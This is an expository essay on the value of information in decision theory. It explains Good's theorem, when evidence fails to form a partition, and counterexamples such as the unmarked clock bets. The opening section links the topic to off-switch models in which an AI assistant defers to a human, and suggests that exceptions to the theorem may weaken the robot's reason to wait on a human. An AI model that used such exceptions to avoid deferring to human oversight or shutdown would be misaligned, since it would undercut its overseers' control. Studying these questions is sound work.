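# The value of information and deference when observations are inexact

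## What it means to observe before acting

In decision theory, the value of information is how much an agent expects to gain by learning something before it chooses, compared with choosing at once. Much information isn't worth the time, money or effort needed to get it. But in 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent never has good reason to refuse free information. The assumptions look harmless, but one of them, about what an observer can learn by looking, causes problems.

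The answer matters for any agent that could consult someone before it acts. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an AI assistant that does not know whether a woman named Alice would like an expensive hotel. It can book the room, do nothing, or propose the plan to her first. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a formal model of a robot and a human who can stop it, likens the robot's reason for waiting on the human to the general reason for wanting free information, so any exceptions to the general reason may also apply to the robot's.

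### A bet on a horse

Ahmed and Salow introduce the basic vocabulary in *Don't Look Now* with a bet on a racehorse called Red Rum. A bettor can stake a dollar on the horse or keep her money. If she bets, she makes a dollar if the horse wins and loses her dollar if it does not.

A possible world is one complete way things might be, as far as the decision goes. For the bare bet two worlds are enough, one where Red Rum wins and one where he loses. A proposition is a set of worlds, namely those in which it is true, and one proposition entails another when every world in the first is also in the second. An option, or act, is a function that assigns a payoff to each world: betting pays 1 in the winning world and −1 in the losing one, and not betting pays 0 in both. (Ahmed and Salow let dollars stand for utility, on the assumption that the bettor cares equally about each extra dollar.)

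Her credence in a proposition is her degree of belief in it, a number between 0 and 1. Her credences in the individual worlds add up to 1, and her credence in a proposition is the sum of her credences in the worlds where it is true. The expected utility of an act is the average of its payoffs across worlds, weighted by her credence in each world. If her credence in a win is 0.6, betting has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2. Not betting has an expected utility of 0, so an agent who maximizes expected utility bets.

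Now suppose that, before she decides, a tipster will tell her whether he thinks Red Rum will win. There are now four worlds, one for each combination of forecast and result. The first row below gives her credences in them.

| | w1: forecast win, wins | w2: forecast win, loses | w3: forecast loss, wins | w4: forecast loss, loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tip | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
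| After the tip, in w1 or w2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| After the tip, in w3 or w4 | 0 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.625 |

The other two rows come from conditionalization, the rule that on learning E, the new credence in H is the old credence in H given E, which is the old credence in H and E together divided by the old credence in E. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks the rule into two steps. The first sets the credence in every world that the evidence excludes to zero, and the second multiplies the remaining credences by a common factor so that they sum to 1, which preserves their ratios. When the bettor hears "win", the credences in w3 and w4 go to zero, and those in the remaining worlds rise from 0.45 and 0.15 to 0.75 and 0.25.

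After a forecast of a win, the bet is worth 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and she takes it. After a forecast of a loss, it is worth −0.25, and she keeps her dollar. She has credence 0.6 that the forecast will be a win, so she expects listening and then choosing to be worth 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, compared with 0.2 for betting straight away. The value of observing is always a comparison like this, which the agent makes in advance using its current credences. Observing can still lead to a worse outcome. In w3, she listens, doesn't bet, and misses a win she would otherwise have had. The calculation also assumes she is sure that she will conditionalize and then choose the better act.

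Ahmed and Salow count an observation as free only if it takes no money or time and forgoes no opportunity. The tipster charges no fee, and the betting window stays open while he talks. They also require that observing not affect any event on which the success of an act depends, so a trial gallop that tires the horse is not free. Observing may change the agent's beliefs about those events, since that is the point of looking. Neth requires that observing leave the agent's options and utilities unchanged, and notes that a real case could easily violate this, since asking Alice about the hotel might change what Alice wants. An agent that declines to look because one of these conditions fails is weighing a drawback of looking, which is not puzzling.

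### The evidence function

The evidence function E specifies what an agent learns in each world, which a list of the things it might hear does not. For each world w, E(w) is the strongest proposition the agent learns by observing in w, the one that entails everything else it learns there. Because a proposition is a set of worlds, E(w) is also the set of worlds the agent cannot rule out when w is actual. Das (2023) uses this form of the function in *The Value of Biased Information*. The economist Geanakoplos (2021) calls it a possibility correspondence in *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus*.

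For the tip, E(w1) and E(w2) are both {w1, w2}, while E(w3) and E(w4) are both {w3, w4}. The bettor learns either that the forecast was a win or that it was a loss. These two propositions are mutually exclusive and jointly exhaustive, so they form a partition. An observation is partitional when its possible contents form a partition and the agent learns each of them in exactly the worlds where it is true. In Geanakoplos's equivalent test, E(w) must be the set of all worlds in which the agent would have had the same evidence as in w. A bettor whose observation passes this test knows what she has learned, because she would have learned the same thing in every world she still considers possible.

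None of this requires a reliable tipster. The bettor thinks he is wrong 30 percent of the time (w2 and w3 together). His forecast is a noisy signal that may mislead her about the race, but she is certain what he forecast, and that is enough for a partition.

### Learning something without learning that one learned it

In another kind of case, the observation itself is uncertain. In *Externalism and the Value of Information*, Das imagines someone about to look at a wall that is crimson, rusty red or cardinal red. She can tell crimson from cardinal red, but she cannot tell rusty red from either.

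| | Crimson | Rusty red | Cardinal red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before looking | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| After looking, if the wall is crimson | 1/9 | 8/9 | 0 |
| After looking, if it is rusty red | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| After looking, if it is cardinal red | 0 | 8/9 | 1/9 |

If the wall is crimson, her evidence is {crimson, rusty red}. If it is cardinal red, her evidence is {rusty red, cardinal red}. If it is rusty red, she learns nothing new. The observation is inexact because its three possible contents overlap, since they all include the rusty-red world.

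Suppose the wall is in fact crimson. The viewer has learned that it is not cardinal red, but she has not learned that this is her evidence. The claim "my evidence is that the wall is not cardinal red" is itself a proposition, and it is true only in the crimson world, because that is the only world in which she gets that evidence. But her evidence leaves the rusty-red world open, and she now gives that world a credence of 8/9. She is therefore only 1/9 confident that she has the evidence she actually has. If she had also learned what her evidence was, she could have inferred that the wall is crimson, and her eyesight is not good enough to settle that. Ahmed and Salow make the same observation about a glimpse of an unmarked clock, where overlaps of this kind occur all the way round the dial.

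Geanakoplos takes roughly the view that a clever enough viewer would work backwards from what she failed to notice. In one of his examples, a racegoer considers two worlds, one where his horse is winning and one where it is losing. If it is winning, he knows it. If it is losing, he cannot face the news, so he still considers both worlds possible. A perfect reasoner in the losing world would notice that no good news had come and conclude that the horse was losing, as Sherlock Holmes drew his conclusion from the dog that did nothing in the night. For Geanakoplos, overlapping evidence is a sign that an agent takes signals at face value, forgets, or does not notice when nothing happens. He thinks an agent aware of the error would sort its worlds into a partition.

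That diagnosis fits the racegoer better than it fits the viewer of the wall. To work backwards, the viewer would need to know which sort of evidence she had, but she did not learn this and cannot work it out by thinking more. Ahmed and Salow concede that it is natural to suppose an agent can always tell what its evidence is, but they find it just as natural to describe a blurred glimpse in a way that conflicts with this, and they think the question is still open.

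Complicated evidence can cause the same kind of doubt as poor eyesight. Dorst (2016), in *Evidence*, describes three engineers who share the same complicated data on whether a plane is safe. One arrives at a credence of 0.9 and another at 0.5. The third settles on 0.7 and wonders whether one of her colleagues has read the data correctly. She knows what the data are but is unsure what they support. Dorst argues that she may be perfectly rational, and he models her uncertainty in the same way, with a set of worlds and, for each world, the worlds it leaves open.

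### Three conditions that make a partition

Das lists three conditions on evidence, each of which matches a property of E.

| Condition | In words | Property of E |
|---|---|---|
| Factivity | Whatever the agent's evidence entails is true. | Reflexive: w is always in E(w). |
| Positive introspection | If the evidence entails P, it entails that it entails P. | Transitive: if v is in E(w), then everything in E(v) is in E(w). |
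| Negative introspection | If the evidence does not entail P, it entails that it does not entail P. | Euclidean: if v is in E(w), then everything in E(w) is in E(v). |

Together, the three conditions make the possible contents of an observation a partition of the worlds. The two introspection conditions jointly require that E(v) = E(w) whenever v is in E(w). So if two possible contents share a world, both equal the evidence the agent would have in that world, which means that different contents never overlap. Factivity puts every world w inside its own E(w), so the contents cover every world. Conversely, any partitional observation meets all three conditions, as one can check with the tipster example.

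Positive introspection is redundant in this list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) points out that a relation that is reflexive and Euclidean is also transitive. If v is in E(w), the Euclidean property puts all of E(w) inside E(v). By reflexivity w is in E(w), so it is also in E(v), and applying the Euclidean property from v puts all of E(v) inside E(w). An observation that is not partitional must therefore violate factivity or negative introspection somewhere.

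Das illustrates the choice between factivity and negative introspection with a simple case. Someone is 0.99 confident that a wall is red and the light is normal, and 0.01 confident that the wall is white under red lamps, in which case it would look exactly the same to her. If her evidence after looking is that the wall is red, whichever world she is in, then both introspection conditions hold but factivity fails, and in the white-wall world she becomes certain of something false. If evidence has to be true, then in the white-wall world she learns nothing, and both worlds stay open. One of them is the red-wall world, where her evidence does entail that the wall is red. So in the white-wall world she lacks that evidence but cannot tell that she lacks it, and negative introspection fails. Positive introspection still holds, as it does for Geanakoplos's racegoer, whose evidence has the same structure.

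In the example with three shades of red, factivity holds but both positive and negative introspection can fail. If the wall is crimson, the viewer has evidence against cardinal red but leaves open a world where she would not have it, so positive introspection fails. If the wall is rusty red, negative introspection fails. Some philosophers reject positive introspection for a more general reason. They argue that if information counts as evidence only when an agent acquired it safely, the agent might acquire something safely without being in a position to tell safely that it had. Das notes that this argument depends on disputed principles about margins for error, and his own case against the partition does not need it.

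The red wall case generalizes. Whenever a source gives an agent evidence P about the external world, there will be some situation that seems the same to the agent, in which P is false and the source delivers the same information. If the agent still has P as evidence there, factivity fails. If it does not, it can't tell that it lacks this evidence, so negative introspection fails. One reply is that evidence only ever concerns appearances. The wall looks red in both worlds, so the viewer learns in both that it looks red, and her evidence again partitions the worlds. This works for the trick lighting. It is less clear that it works for crimson and rusty red, since a viewer might be as unsure of exactly how a shade looks to her as she is of which shade it is.

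## Good's theorem and where it needs a partition

Good wrote his three-page 1967 paper to answer a question from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who was examining the view that a probability is a logical relation between a statement and a body of evidence. Torsell (2024) retells Ayer's example in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. A racehorse called Eclipse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride him, and a different probability given that fact and many others about the race. On the logical view, both probabilities are correct relative to their own evidence. But anyone about to bet would rather use the second, and Ayer thought the logical view could not explain why.

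Good answered Ayer with a theorem about choice, set in Leonard Savage's decision theory, where probabilities are an agent's own credences and a rational agent maximizes expected utility. The theorem is about gathering new evidence, but Ayer had asked about using evidence one already has. Good replied that evidence one already has is a kind of record, and that consulting the record is itself a free observation. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, think he confused two maxims, one about basing beliefs on all of one's evidence and one about seeking more, and that only the second follows from the theorem.

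The result is older than Good's paper. Ramsey (1990) proved a version of it in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, two manuscript pages from the 1920s that were published long after his death. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published her own argument in 1931. Her example was a playing card drawn from a full pack and lying face down, so the probability that it is a court card is 3/13, but it has a mark on its back, and only 1/5 of the marked cards are court cards. David Blackwell extended the result in "Comparison of Experiments" (1951), and Savage gave a proof in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, argues that the real contribution of this work was a definition of the value of gathering evidence, and he credits Hosiasson with publishing it first.

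### A formula for the value of looking

Let u(a, w) be the payoff of option a in world w. Let best(P) be the option with the highest expected utility once the agent has conditionalized on P. (If several options tie, assume the agent has some fixed way of picking one.) An agent who looks in world w learns E(w), chooses best(E(w)), and gets whatever that option pays in w. Before looking, the agent doesn't know which world is actual, so it averages over all of them:

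V(look) = the sum over all worlds w of Cr(w) × u(best(E(w)), w)

If the agent chooses at once, it takes the same option in every world. Call this option a₀, the one with the highest expected utility by its current credences:

V(now) = the sum over all worlds w of Cr(w) × u(a₀, w)

By Good's theorem, V(look) is at least as great as V(now) whenever the observation is free and partitional. The payoffs in V(look) are the ones the agent would actually receive, which may differ from what it would expect after looking, since evidence can make an agent too optimistic.

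### The proof

The proof starts from V(look) and reaches V(now) in four steps. P stands for any of the possible contents of the observation.

| Line | Quantity | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The sum over all worlds w of Cr(w) × u(best(E(w)), w) | This is V(look). |
| 2 | = for each P, the sum over the worlds where the agent **learns** P of Cr(w) × u(best(P), w), all added together | Sort the worlds by what the agent learns in them. |
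| 3 | = for each P, the sum over the worlds where P **is true** of Cr(w) × u(best(P), w), all added together | The agent learns P in exactly the worlds where P is true. |
| 4 | ≥ for each P, the sum over the worlds where P is true of Cr(w) × u(a₀, w), all added together | Given P, no option does better than best(P). |
| 5 | = the sum over all worlds w of Cr(w) × u(a₀, w) | Each world is in exactly one P. This is V(now). |

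Line 4 follows from the definition of conditional credence. The expected utility of an option given P is the sum over the P-worlds of Cr(w) × u(a, w), divided by Cr(P). The divisor is the same for every option, so dividing by it doesn't change which option does best.

The proof uses the partition assumption at line 3. Line 2 holds for any evidence function, because in each world the agent learns exactly one strongest proposition. But an agent that conditionalizes on P chooses the option that does best on average across all the worlds where P is true. If it learns P in only some of those worlds, that option may do badly in the worlds where it learns P. For the viewer of the red wall, "not cardinal red" is true in the crimson world and the rusty-red world, which together have a credence of 0.9. She learns it only in the crimson world, which has a credence of 0.1. When she learns it, she therefore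 chooses the option that does best on average across both worlds, and that average gives most of its weight to the rusty-red world, where she would not have learned it.

Line 5 also relies on the partition, but this adds no further condition. If the agent learns each content in exactly the worlds where it is true, the contents don't overlap and together they cover every world.

Ahmed and Salow explain the proof by comparing it to tax policy. A government that wants to maximize total net income can apply one tax regime to the whole country or give each state the regime that is best for its residents. The second policy can't do worse, because it does at least as well in every state and everyone lives in exactly one state. The argument would fail if the government counted some residents in more than one state when choosing the regimes, and an agent with overlapping evidence does something similar.

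### Noisy tips

Noise does not invalidate line 3. Suppose the bettor gives Red Rum an even chance of winning, and the tipster is right 70 percent of the time whether the horse wins or loses. The bet still wins or loses a dollar, so betting at once and abstaining are both worth 0. If she listens first, she bets when the tipster forecasts a win and abstains when the tipster forecasts a loss.

| | Forecast win, wins | Forecast win, loses | Forecast loss, wins | Forecast loss, loses |
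|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Payoff if she bets at once | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Payoff if she listens first | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

So V(look) = 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.2, and she should be willing to pay up to 20 cents for the tip. More generally, if the tipster is right with probability r, and r is at least 0.5, his tip is worth r − 0.5, which ranges from nothing if he is guessing to 0.5 if he is always right. A tipster who is usually wrong is also useful, because she can bet when he forecasts a loss. The tip never has negative value, however unreliable he is, because she always knows what he forecast.

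Ramsey's proof already covered signals like this. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms describes how Ramsey imagined an agent whose best choice depends on one proposition, and who learns the truth of another that only changes the probability of the first. Ramsey plotted the expected utility of the best option against the agent's credence. For the bet on Red Rum, this graph stays at 0 up to a credence of 0.5 and then rises in a straight line to 1. The tip moves her credence from 0.5 to either 0.7 or 0.3, with equal probability. The graph's height is 0.4 at 0.7 and 0 at 0.3, an average of 0.2, compared with 0 at her original credence of 0.5. If a graph never bends downward, the average of its heights at several points is at least its height at the average point.

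Pettigrew points out that learning something true can sometimes leave a person worse off, so the theorem is less obvious than it can look. Suppose someone thinks sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying indoors has a utility of 8 for her whatever the weather. Going out has a utility of 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, an average of 7, so she plans to stay in. Then she learns that it isn't raining. Going out now has an expected utility of 10, so she goes, and if it is windy she gets 6 instead of the 8 she would have had indoors. But if she finds out whether it is raining before she decides, she will get 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 8 in rain, an average of about 9.3, compared with 8 if she decides without finding out. The evidence may mislead her, but beforehand she expects the benefit of learning it to outweigh that risk.

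Looking is strictly better than choosing at once if the agent has some credence that she will learn something that makes a₀ no longer one of the best options. Otherwise the two are worth the same. Suppose the bettor starts 0.9 confident that Red Rum will win. If the same tipster forecasts a loss, her credence falls only to about 0.79, and she bets anyway. Listening is then worth 0.8, the same as betting at once. Pettigrew also credits Hosiasson with a more general result. If two partitional observations cost the same, and one always gives at least as much information as the other, the more informative one is never worth less.

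### When nothing becomes certain

An agent that conditionalizes on P becomes certain of P, but some observations leave it less than certain. Suppose the bettor half hears the tip over the crowd and ends up 0.8 confident that the tipster said "win". The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases, called probability kinematics. It applies when an observation changes the agent's credences in the members of some partition but not its credences given each member. The new credence in H is an average of the old credences in H given each member, weighted by the new credences in the members. The bettor's new credence in a win is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

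Graves (1989) proved in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* that free information of this kind never has negative expected value either. Suppose the bettor thinks she is equally likely to end up 0.8 or 0.2 confident that the tipster said "win". She takes the bet in the first case, where it is worth 0.24, and declines it in the second, so half hearing the tip is worth 0.12, compared with 0.2 for hearing it clearly.

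This figure depends on a premise that Skyrms calls condition M. Her present credence in any proposition, on the supposition that she will end up with certain final credences, must equal her final credence in it. So if she supposes that she will end up 0.8 confident that the tipster said "win", she must now be 0.8 confident, on that supposition, that he will have said it. Suppose she instead thinks the noise tends to reverse what she hears, and so is only 0.2 confident on the same supposition. The bet she would take after listening is then worth −0.24 by her present credences, and listening is worth −0.12. Skyrms's own example is Ulysses, who expects the sirens' song to convince him that the rocks are not dangerous. He doesn't regard his future opinion as a good reason to think so now, and he has himself tied up.

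Condition M restores a partition. In Skyrms's sketch of Graves's proof, each possible world also specifies which credences the agent will end up with. The propositions "my final credences will be these" exclude one another and cover every case. Under M, the agent's present credences are just what they would be if it were going to learn one of these propositions and conditionalize on it, so Good's proof works as before. Skyrms shows that M is enough even when there is no external observation and the agent only expects to think the matter over.

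The viewer of the wall does not satisfy M. She ends up with a credence of 1/9 in crimson only if the wall is crimson. Her present credence in crimson, conditional on ending up with that credence, is therefore 1, but M requires it to be 1/9. So Graves's result extends the theorem to uncertain evidence but does not cover her kind of uncertainty.

### The other premises

Good made several other assumptions, each of which can fail even when the observation is partitional. One is that the agent is certain it will conditionalize and then choose the best option, which fails if the agent is unsure how it will update. The others concern the agent's credences and how it evaluates options.

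**Expected utility.** The economist Maurice Allais described two choices between prizes that depend on a lottery ticket numbered from 1 to 100.

| | Tickets 1–89 | Ticket 90 | Tickets 91–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | £1m | £1m | £1m |
| Option B | £1m | £0 | £5m |
| Option C | £0 | £1m | £1m |
| Option D | £0 | £0 | £5m |

Allais claimed that many people prefer A to B and D to C, and that these preferences are rational. No one who maximizes expected utility can have both. Now suppose the ticket holder can find out whether her number is above 89 before she chooses. If it is not, A and B pay the same, and so do C and D. If it is, both choices are between a certain £1m and a 10/11 chance of £5m. If she would then take the certain £1m, looking before she chooses between C and D gives her the same payoffs as C, but she prefers D. If she would take the gamble, looking before she chooses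 between A and B gives her the same payoffs as B, but she prefers A. Either way, she would rather not look before one of the two choices. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory permits Allais's preferences, so, as Pettigrew notes, an agent who follows it will sometimes turn down free evidence.

**Precise credences.** Bradley and Steele consider an agent whose beliefs are best represented by a set of probability functions. Ten black and ten white marbles are divided between two urns, ten to an urn, in unknown proportions. A coin toss selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. A bet gains 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. Before the agent learns which urn the coin selected, its credence in black is exactly 0.5, so the bet has an expected utility of 1. Once it learns the urn, it has no definite credence in black, because that urn might hold any number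 of black marbles from zero to ten, and the bet's expected utility ranges from −1 to 3. If the agent always picks the option with the highest minimum expected utility, it will refuse the bet and get 0. Foreseeing this, it would pay any amount less than 1 to avoid learning the urn.

Bradley and Steele take this as a reason to reject that decision rule and keep imprecise credences. They defend a more permissive rule, under which an agent may choose an option unless some alternative beats it according to every probability function in the agent's set. They prove that this rule never requires an agent to pay to avoid free evidence, though it sometimes allows the agent to do so.

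**States independent of acts.** In Savage's theory, the agent's credence in a state of the world does not depend on which option it is considering. Jeffrey's evidential decision theory drops this assumption and evaluates each act by the agent's credences given that it performs the act. Skyrms shows the effect with a version of Newcomb's problem. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A fairly reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Taking only the opaque box is evidence that it contains the million, so an evidential decision theorist leaves the transparent one.

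Suppose the predictor first offers the agent a look inside the opaque box, and warns that her predictions are just as accurate for people who look. After looking, the agent will prefer to take both boxes whatever it sees, and taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty. So it refuses to look. Skyrms shows that the theorem still holds in causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it causes and ignores what it is evidence for, provided the observation only gives information about the state of the world.

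**Countable additivity.** The proof above sums credences over finitely many worlds. With infinitely many, the same steps need countable additivity, which requires that the credence that at least one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive propositions is true equals the sum of the credences in each. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, include it among the theorem's conditions and credit Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2008) with showing that the theorem can fail without it.

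A standard puzzle about infinite lotteries shows how. Two machines each pick a positive whole number, and a bettor thinks no number is likelier than any other. She must give each number a credence of 0, although she is certain that each machine picked some number, so her credences are not countably additive. By symmetry, she might be 0.5 confident that the second number is larger than the first. But if she learns the first number, whatever it is, she becomes certain that the second is larger, because all but finitely many numbers are larger than the first. She would now refuse to pay 90 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the second number is larger, but she would be sure to buy it after looking at the first number. By her current credences, she is therefore better off not looking.

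### A failure with every other premise in place

Pettigrew gives an example that meets every condition of Good's theorem except that the possible pieces of evidence don't form a partition. A handkerchief in someone's pocket is rose, teal or ochre, and a second person gives each colour a credence of 1/3. If she asks, the owner will say "rose or teal" if it is rose or teal, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. She can then accept or decline a gamble that gains 3 if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 if it isn't.

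The example works only if she, like the viewer of the wall, does not know which evidence she has. Otherwise she could infer from "teal or ochre" that the handkerchief is ochre. Such ignorance is hard to believe if the evidence is a spoken answer, and easier to believe if it is a glimpse of a colour.

Before she asks, the gamble is worth (−2 + 3 − 2)/3 = −1/3, so she would decline it. After either answer, her credence in teal is 1/2, so the gamble seems to be worth 0.5 and she accepts it. If she asks first, she therefore takes the gamble in every world, and V(look) is −1/3, compared with 0 for choosing at once. Her credences are precise and countably additive, she maximizes expected utility, and her choice doesn't affect the colour. The proof fails at line 3, which counts the teal world under both answers. "Teal or ochre" is true in the teal world, but she learns it only in the ochre world.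 The double counting adds a second gain of 3 with a credence of 1/3, which gives a total of 2/3 instead of the correct −1/3.

Following earlier work by Skyrms, Simon Huttegger and Michael Nielsen use a different measure of the value of looking. They take how well the agent expects to do after it has looked, averaged over what it might learn. The two measures agree whenever the observation is partitional. In the handkerchief example, theirs gives 0.5, so asking seems worthwhile. Pettigrew rejects their measure because, in a similar case, looking scores higher than not looking even though the agent knows in advance that looking will lead it to a losing bet. In the handkerchief example, the optimism that raises the score to 0.5 comes from the same evidence that leads the person asking into a bad gamble, and she can see this before she asks.

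## The unmarked clock, where looking first loses money

The person who asks about the handkerchief makes a bad bet, but she wins if the handkerchief is teal. Ahmed and Salow describe a bettor who does worse. If she looks before betting, she loses her stake in every possible world, and she can work this out before she looks. They take the example from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who uses it to argue that a person can know something without knowing that she knows it.

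### A hand at one of sixty positions

Williamson (2013), in *Very Improbable Knowing*, imagines an observer who looks from some distance at a plain dial with one hand and no marks. The hand can point in any of several evenly spaced directions. Ahmed and Salow use 60, numbered from 0 to 59. D is the hand's true position. The observer can see roughly where the hand is pointing, but she can't tell neighbouring positions apart.

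Suppose D is 53. If she judged that the hand was at exactly 53, she would be right only by luck, because she could easily have made the same judgement with the hand at 52 or 54. She doesn't need this luck if she judges only that the hand is at 52, 53 or 54. Williamson calls this room around the truth a margin for error. He thinks a judgement without one is not reliable enough to count as knowledge, and he identifies a person's evidence with what she knows. With a margin of one position on each side, the evidence function is E(D) = {D − 1, D, D + 1}, where 59 and 0 count as neighbours.

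So when the hand is at 52, her evidence is {51, 52, 53}. Like the viewer of the wall, she can't tell that this is her evidence, because it doesn't rule out that the hand is at 53, in which case her evidence would be {52, 53, 54}.

Before the glance, she gives each position a credence of 1/60. Afterwards she gives each of the three open positions a credence of 1/3, so she is only 1/3 confident that she has the evidence she has. Williamson shows that with a margin of h positions on each side, this credence is 1/(2h + 1). If the dial had 3,600 positions and her eyesight stayed the same, h would be 60 and the credence would be 1/121. She would then know that the hand was in a certain range, while being almost certain, on her evidence, that she did not know this.

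### Two bets at 60 cents

Two bets are on sale for 60 cents each. ODD pays a dollar if D is odd, and EVEN pays a dollar if D is even. The bettor can buy one, both or neither, and she can choose now or after a free look at the clock.

Half of the positions are odd, so before she looks, each bet has a 50% chance of gaining 40 cents and a 50% chance of losing 60. Each is worth −10 cents, so if she chooses without looking, she buys neither. Suppose she looks, and the hand is at 52. She can't rule out 51, 52 or 53, and two of these are odd. Her credence that D is odd rises to 2/3, so ODD now seems to be worth 2/3 of a dollar minus 60 cents, or about 6.7 cents. She buys it and loses 60 cents, because 52 is even.

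| Value in cents, with the hand at 52 | ODD | EVEN | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By her credences before looking | −10 | −10 | −20 | 0 |
| By her credences after looking | 6.7 | −26.7 | −20 | 0 |
| What she would actually get | −60 | 40 | −20 | 0 |

The same thing happens wherever the hand is, because both neighbours of an even number are odd and vice versa. The glance always makes her 2/3 confident of the wrong answer, and she always buys the losing bet. V(look) is therefore −60 cents and V(now) is 0, so she should be willing to pay anything less than 60 cents to avoid seeing the dial. To foresee this, she only needs to know how the clock works, how good her eyesight is, and that she will conditionalize and then choose the best option. Good's theorem already assumes she knows the last of these.

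If her evidence after looking is {51, 52, 53}, she buys ODD, even though she knows all along that ODD loses when that is her evidence. She can't conclude that ODD will lose, because she doesn't know that {51, 52, 53} is her evidence.

Ahmed and Salow suspect that the size of the margin is vague, and say that the problem arises for any fixed margin above a certain minimum. With a margin of two positions instead of one, three of the five open positions would share the true position's parity, so a glance would help her choose between ODD and EVEN. But suppose the bets are on colours, and positions 0 and 1 are black, 2 and 3 white, 4 and 5 black, and so on round the dial. Three of the five open positions then always have the opposite colour to the true position, and she will buy the losing bet at any price between 50 and 60 cents.

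### How the proof miscounts

In the proof of Good's theorem, line 2 sums over the worlds where the bettor learns a content P, and line 3 sums over the worlds where P is true. If P is {51, 52, 53}, she buys ODD after learning it. She learns P only at 52, where ODD loses 60 cents. But P is also true at 51 and 53, where ODD gains 40 cents each time, so the total across all three worlds is a gain of 20 cents. There are 60 contents like this one, and each world has a credence of 1/60. So line 2 comes to −60 cents, which is the true value of looking, and line 3 comes to +20 cents.

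The credences in the members of a partition add up to 1, but the prior credences in these 60 contents are 3/60 each and add up to 3, because three contents are true in every world. Line 3 therefore counts each world three times, once with the losing bet she would actually buy there and once with each of the two winning bets she would buy if the hand were one position to either side.

Dividing the total by three does not fix the mistake, because it gives a gain of 6.7 cents when she loses 60 cents every time. The 6.7 cents is what she will expect to gain once she has looked, and it is also the value of looking on the measure that Huttegger and Nielsen prefer.

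### Whether she could tell what her evidence is

A defender of the advice to look first can deny that a glance gives the bettor evidence of this kind. Some philosophers think that if a person knows something, she also knows, or at least can know, that she knows it. This is the KK principle, which is positive introspection applied to knowledge.

The KK principle conflicts with the clock example if the observer knows her own margin for error. Suppose the hand is at 52, so she knows it isn't at 54. By the KK principle, she knows that she knows this. But she also knows that if the hand were at 53, she couldn't rule out 54. She can therefore infer that the hand isn't at 53, which she can't know with a margin of one position. Williamson concludes that the KK principle is false.

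Others, including Daniel Greco and Robert Stalnaker according to Das, deny that an observer can know a principle about her own margin for error. Das and Salow also deny it in a joint paper, so Salow, one of the two philosophers who devised the bets, has doubts about the argument that usually supports this picture of evidence. The bets also assume that an observer can know such a principle, since a bettor who did not know her margin could not be sure that looking would make her lose.

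Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, argues that the reasoning behind margins for error does not cover every case of inexact knowledge. That reasoning requires similar situations in which the quantity is slightly different. Sometimes there are none, as might be the case if a clock's hand rusted in place long ago. This is less of a problem for the bettor's clock if its hand could easily have stopped a little to either side.

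Cohen and Comesaña (2013), in *Williamson on Gettier Cases and Epistemic Logic*, keep the KK principle and argue that the margin depends on how things appear, whereas Williamson makes it depend on how they are. In their example, it feels like 70 degrees to someone who cannot detect differences smaller than 5 degrees, so she knows that it is between 65 and 75. She tells a friend indoors that it is at least 65, and a thermometer then shows that it is 69. On Williamson's view she did not know what she told her friend, because at 69 degrees she could not rule out 64. Cohen and Comesaña find this hard to believe, since the actual temperature was well within the range she had allowed for.

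The same change would make the clock harmless. Suppose the hand appears to be at its true position or at one of the two neighbours, each with probability 1/3, and the bettor knows exactly where it appears to be. If it appears to be at 52, it is equally likely to be at 51, 52 or 53, so she is again 2/3 confident that D is odd, and she buys ODD. But this time she is right two times out of three. Looking is worth 2/3 × 40 − 1/3 × 60, or about 6.7 cents, while choosing at once is worth nothing. The appearance is a noisy signal, like the tipster's forecast, and Good's theorem applies to it.

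McCutcheon (2018) makes a related criticism in *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock*. On the standard view, an observer who estimates the hand's position is making a measurement with ordinary observational error. McCutcheon argues that an ideal agent can make random errors but not systematic ones. The paper is about how David Christensen and Adam Elga used the clock in epistemology, but the same criticism seems to apply to the bettor, whose error is systematic because she picks the wrong bet every time.

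These replies assume that the bettor can tell exactly how the hand appears to her. Williamson thinks that positions she can't tell apart may still look different to her, in ways she also can't tell apart. He turns this into a general argument in *The KK Principle and Rotational Symmetry*. Suppose a second world is just like the actual one, except that the hand and its appearance have both turned through the same tiny angle. If the angle is small enough, she can't rule out that she is in the second world. In the second world, she can't rule out a third, where everything has turned through the same angle again. If the KK principle holds, she can't rule out in the first world anything she can't rule out in the second, so she can't rule out the third world either. Repeating this step covers the whole dial, so she has learned nothing about where the hand is. To avoid this result, one has to say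 that she can detect any turn, however small.

The argument mainly requires that the model as a whole treat every direction alike. The margin can vary, and her eyesight can be biased. A model could avoid the argument by dividing the dial into fixed sectors, such as 0 to 2 and 3 to 5, and letting her learn which sector the hand is in. But then she could tell 2 from 3 but not 1 from 2, and nothing about the clock or her eyes would explain the difference.

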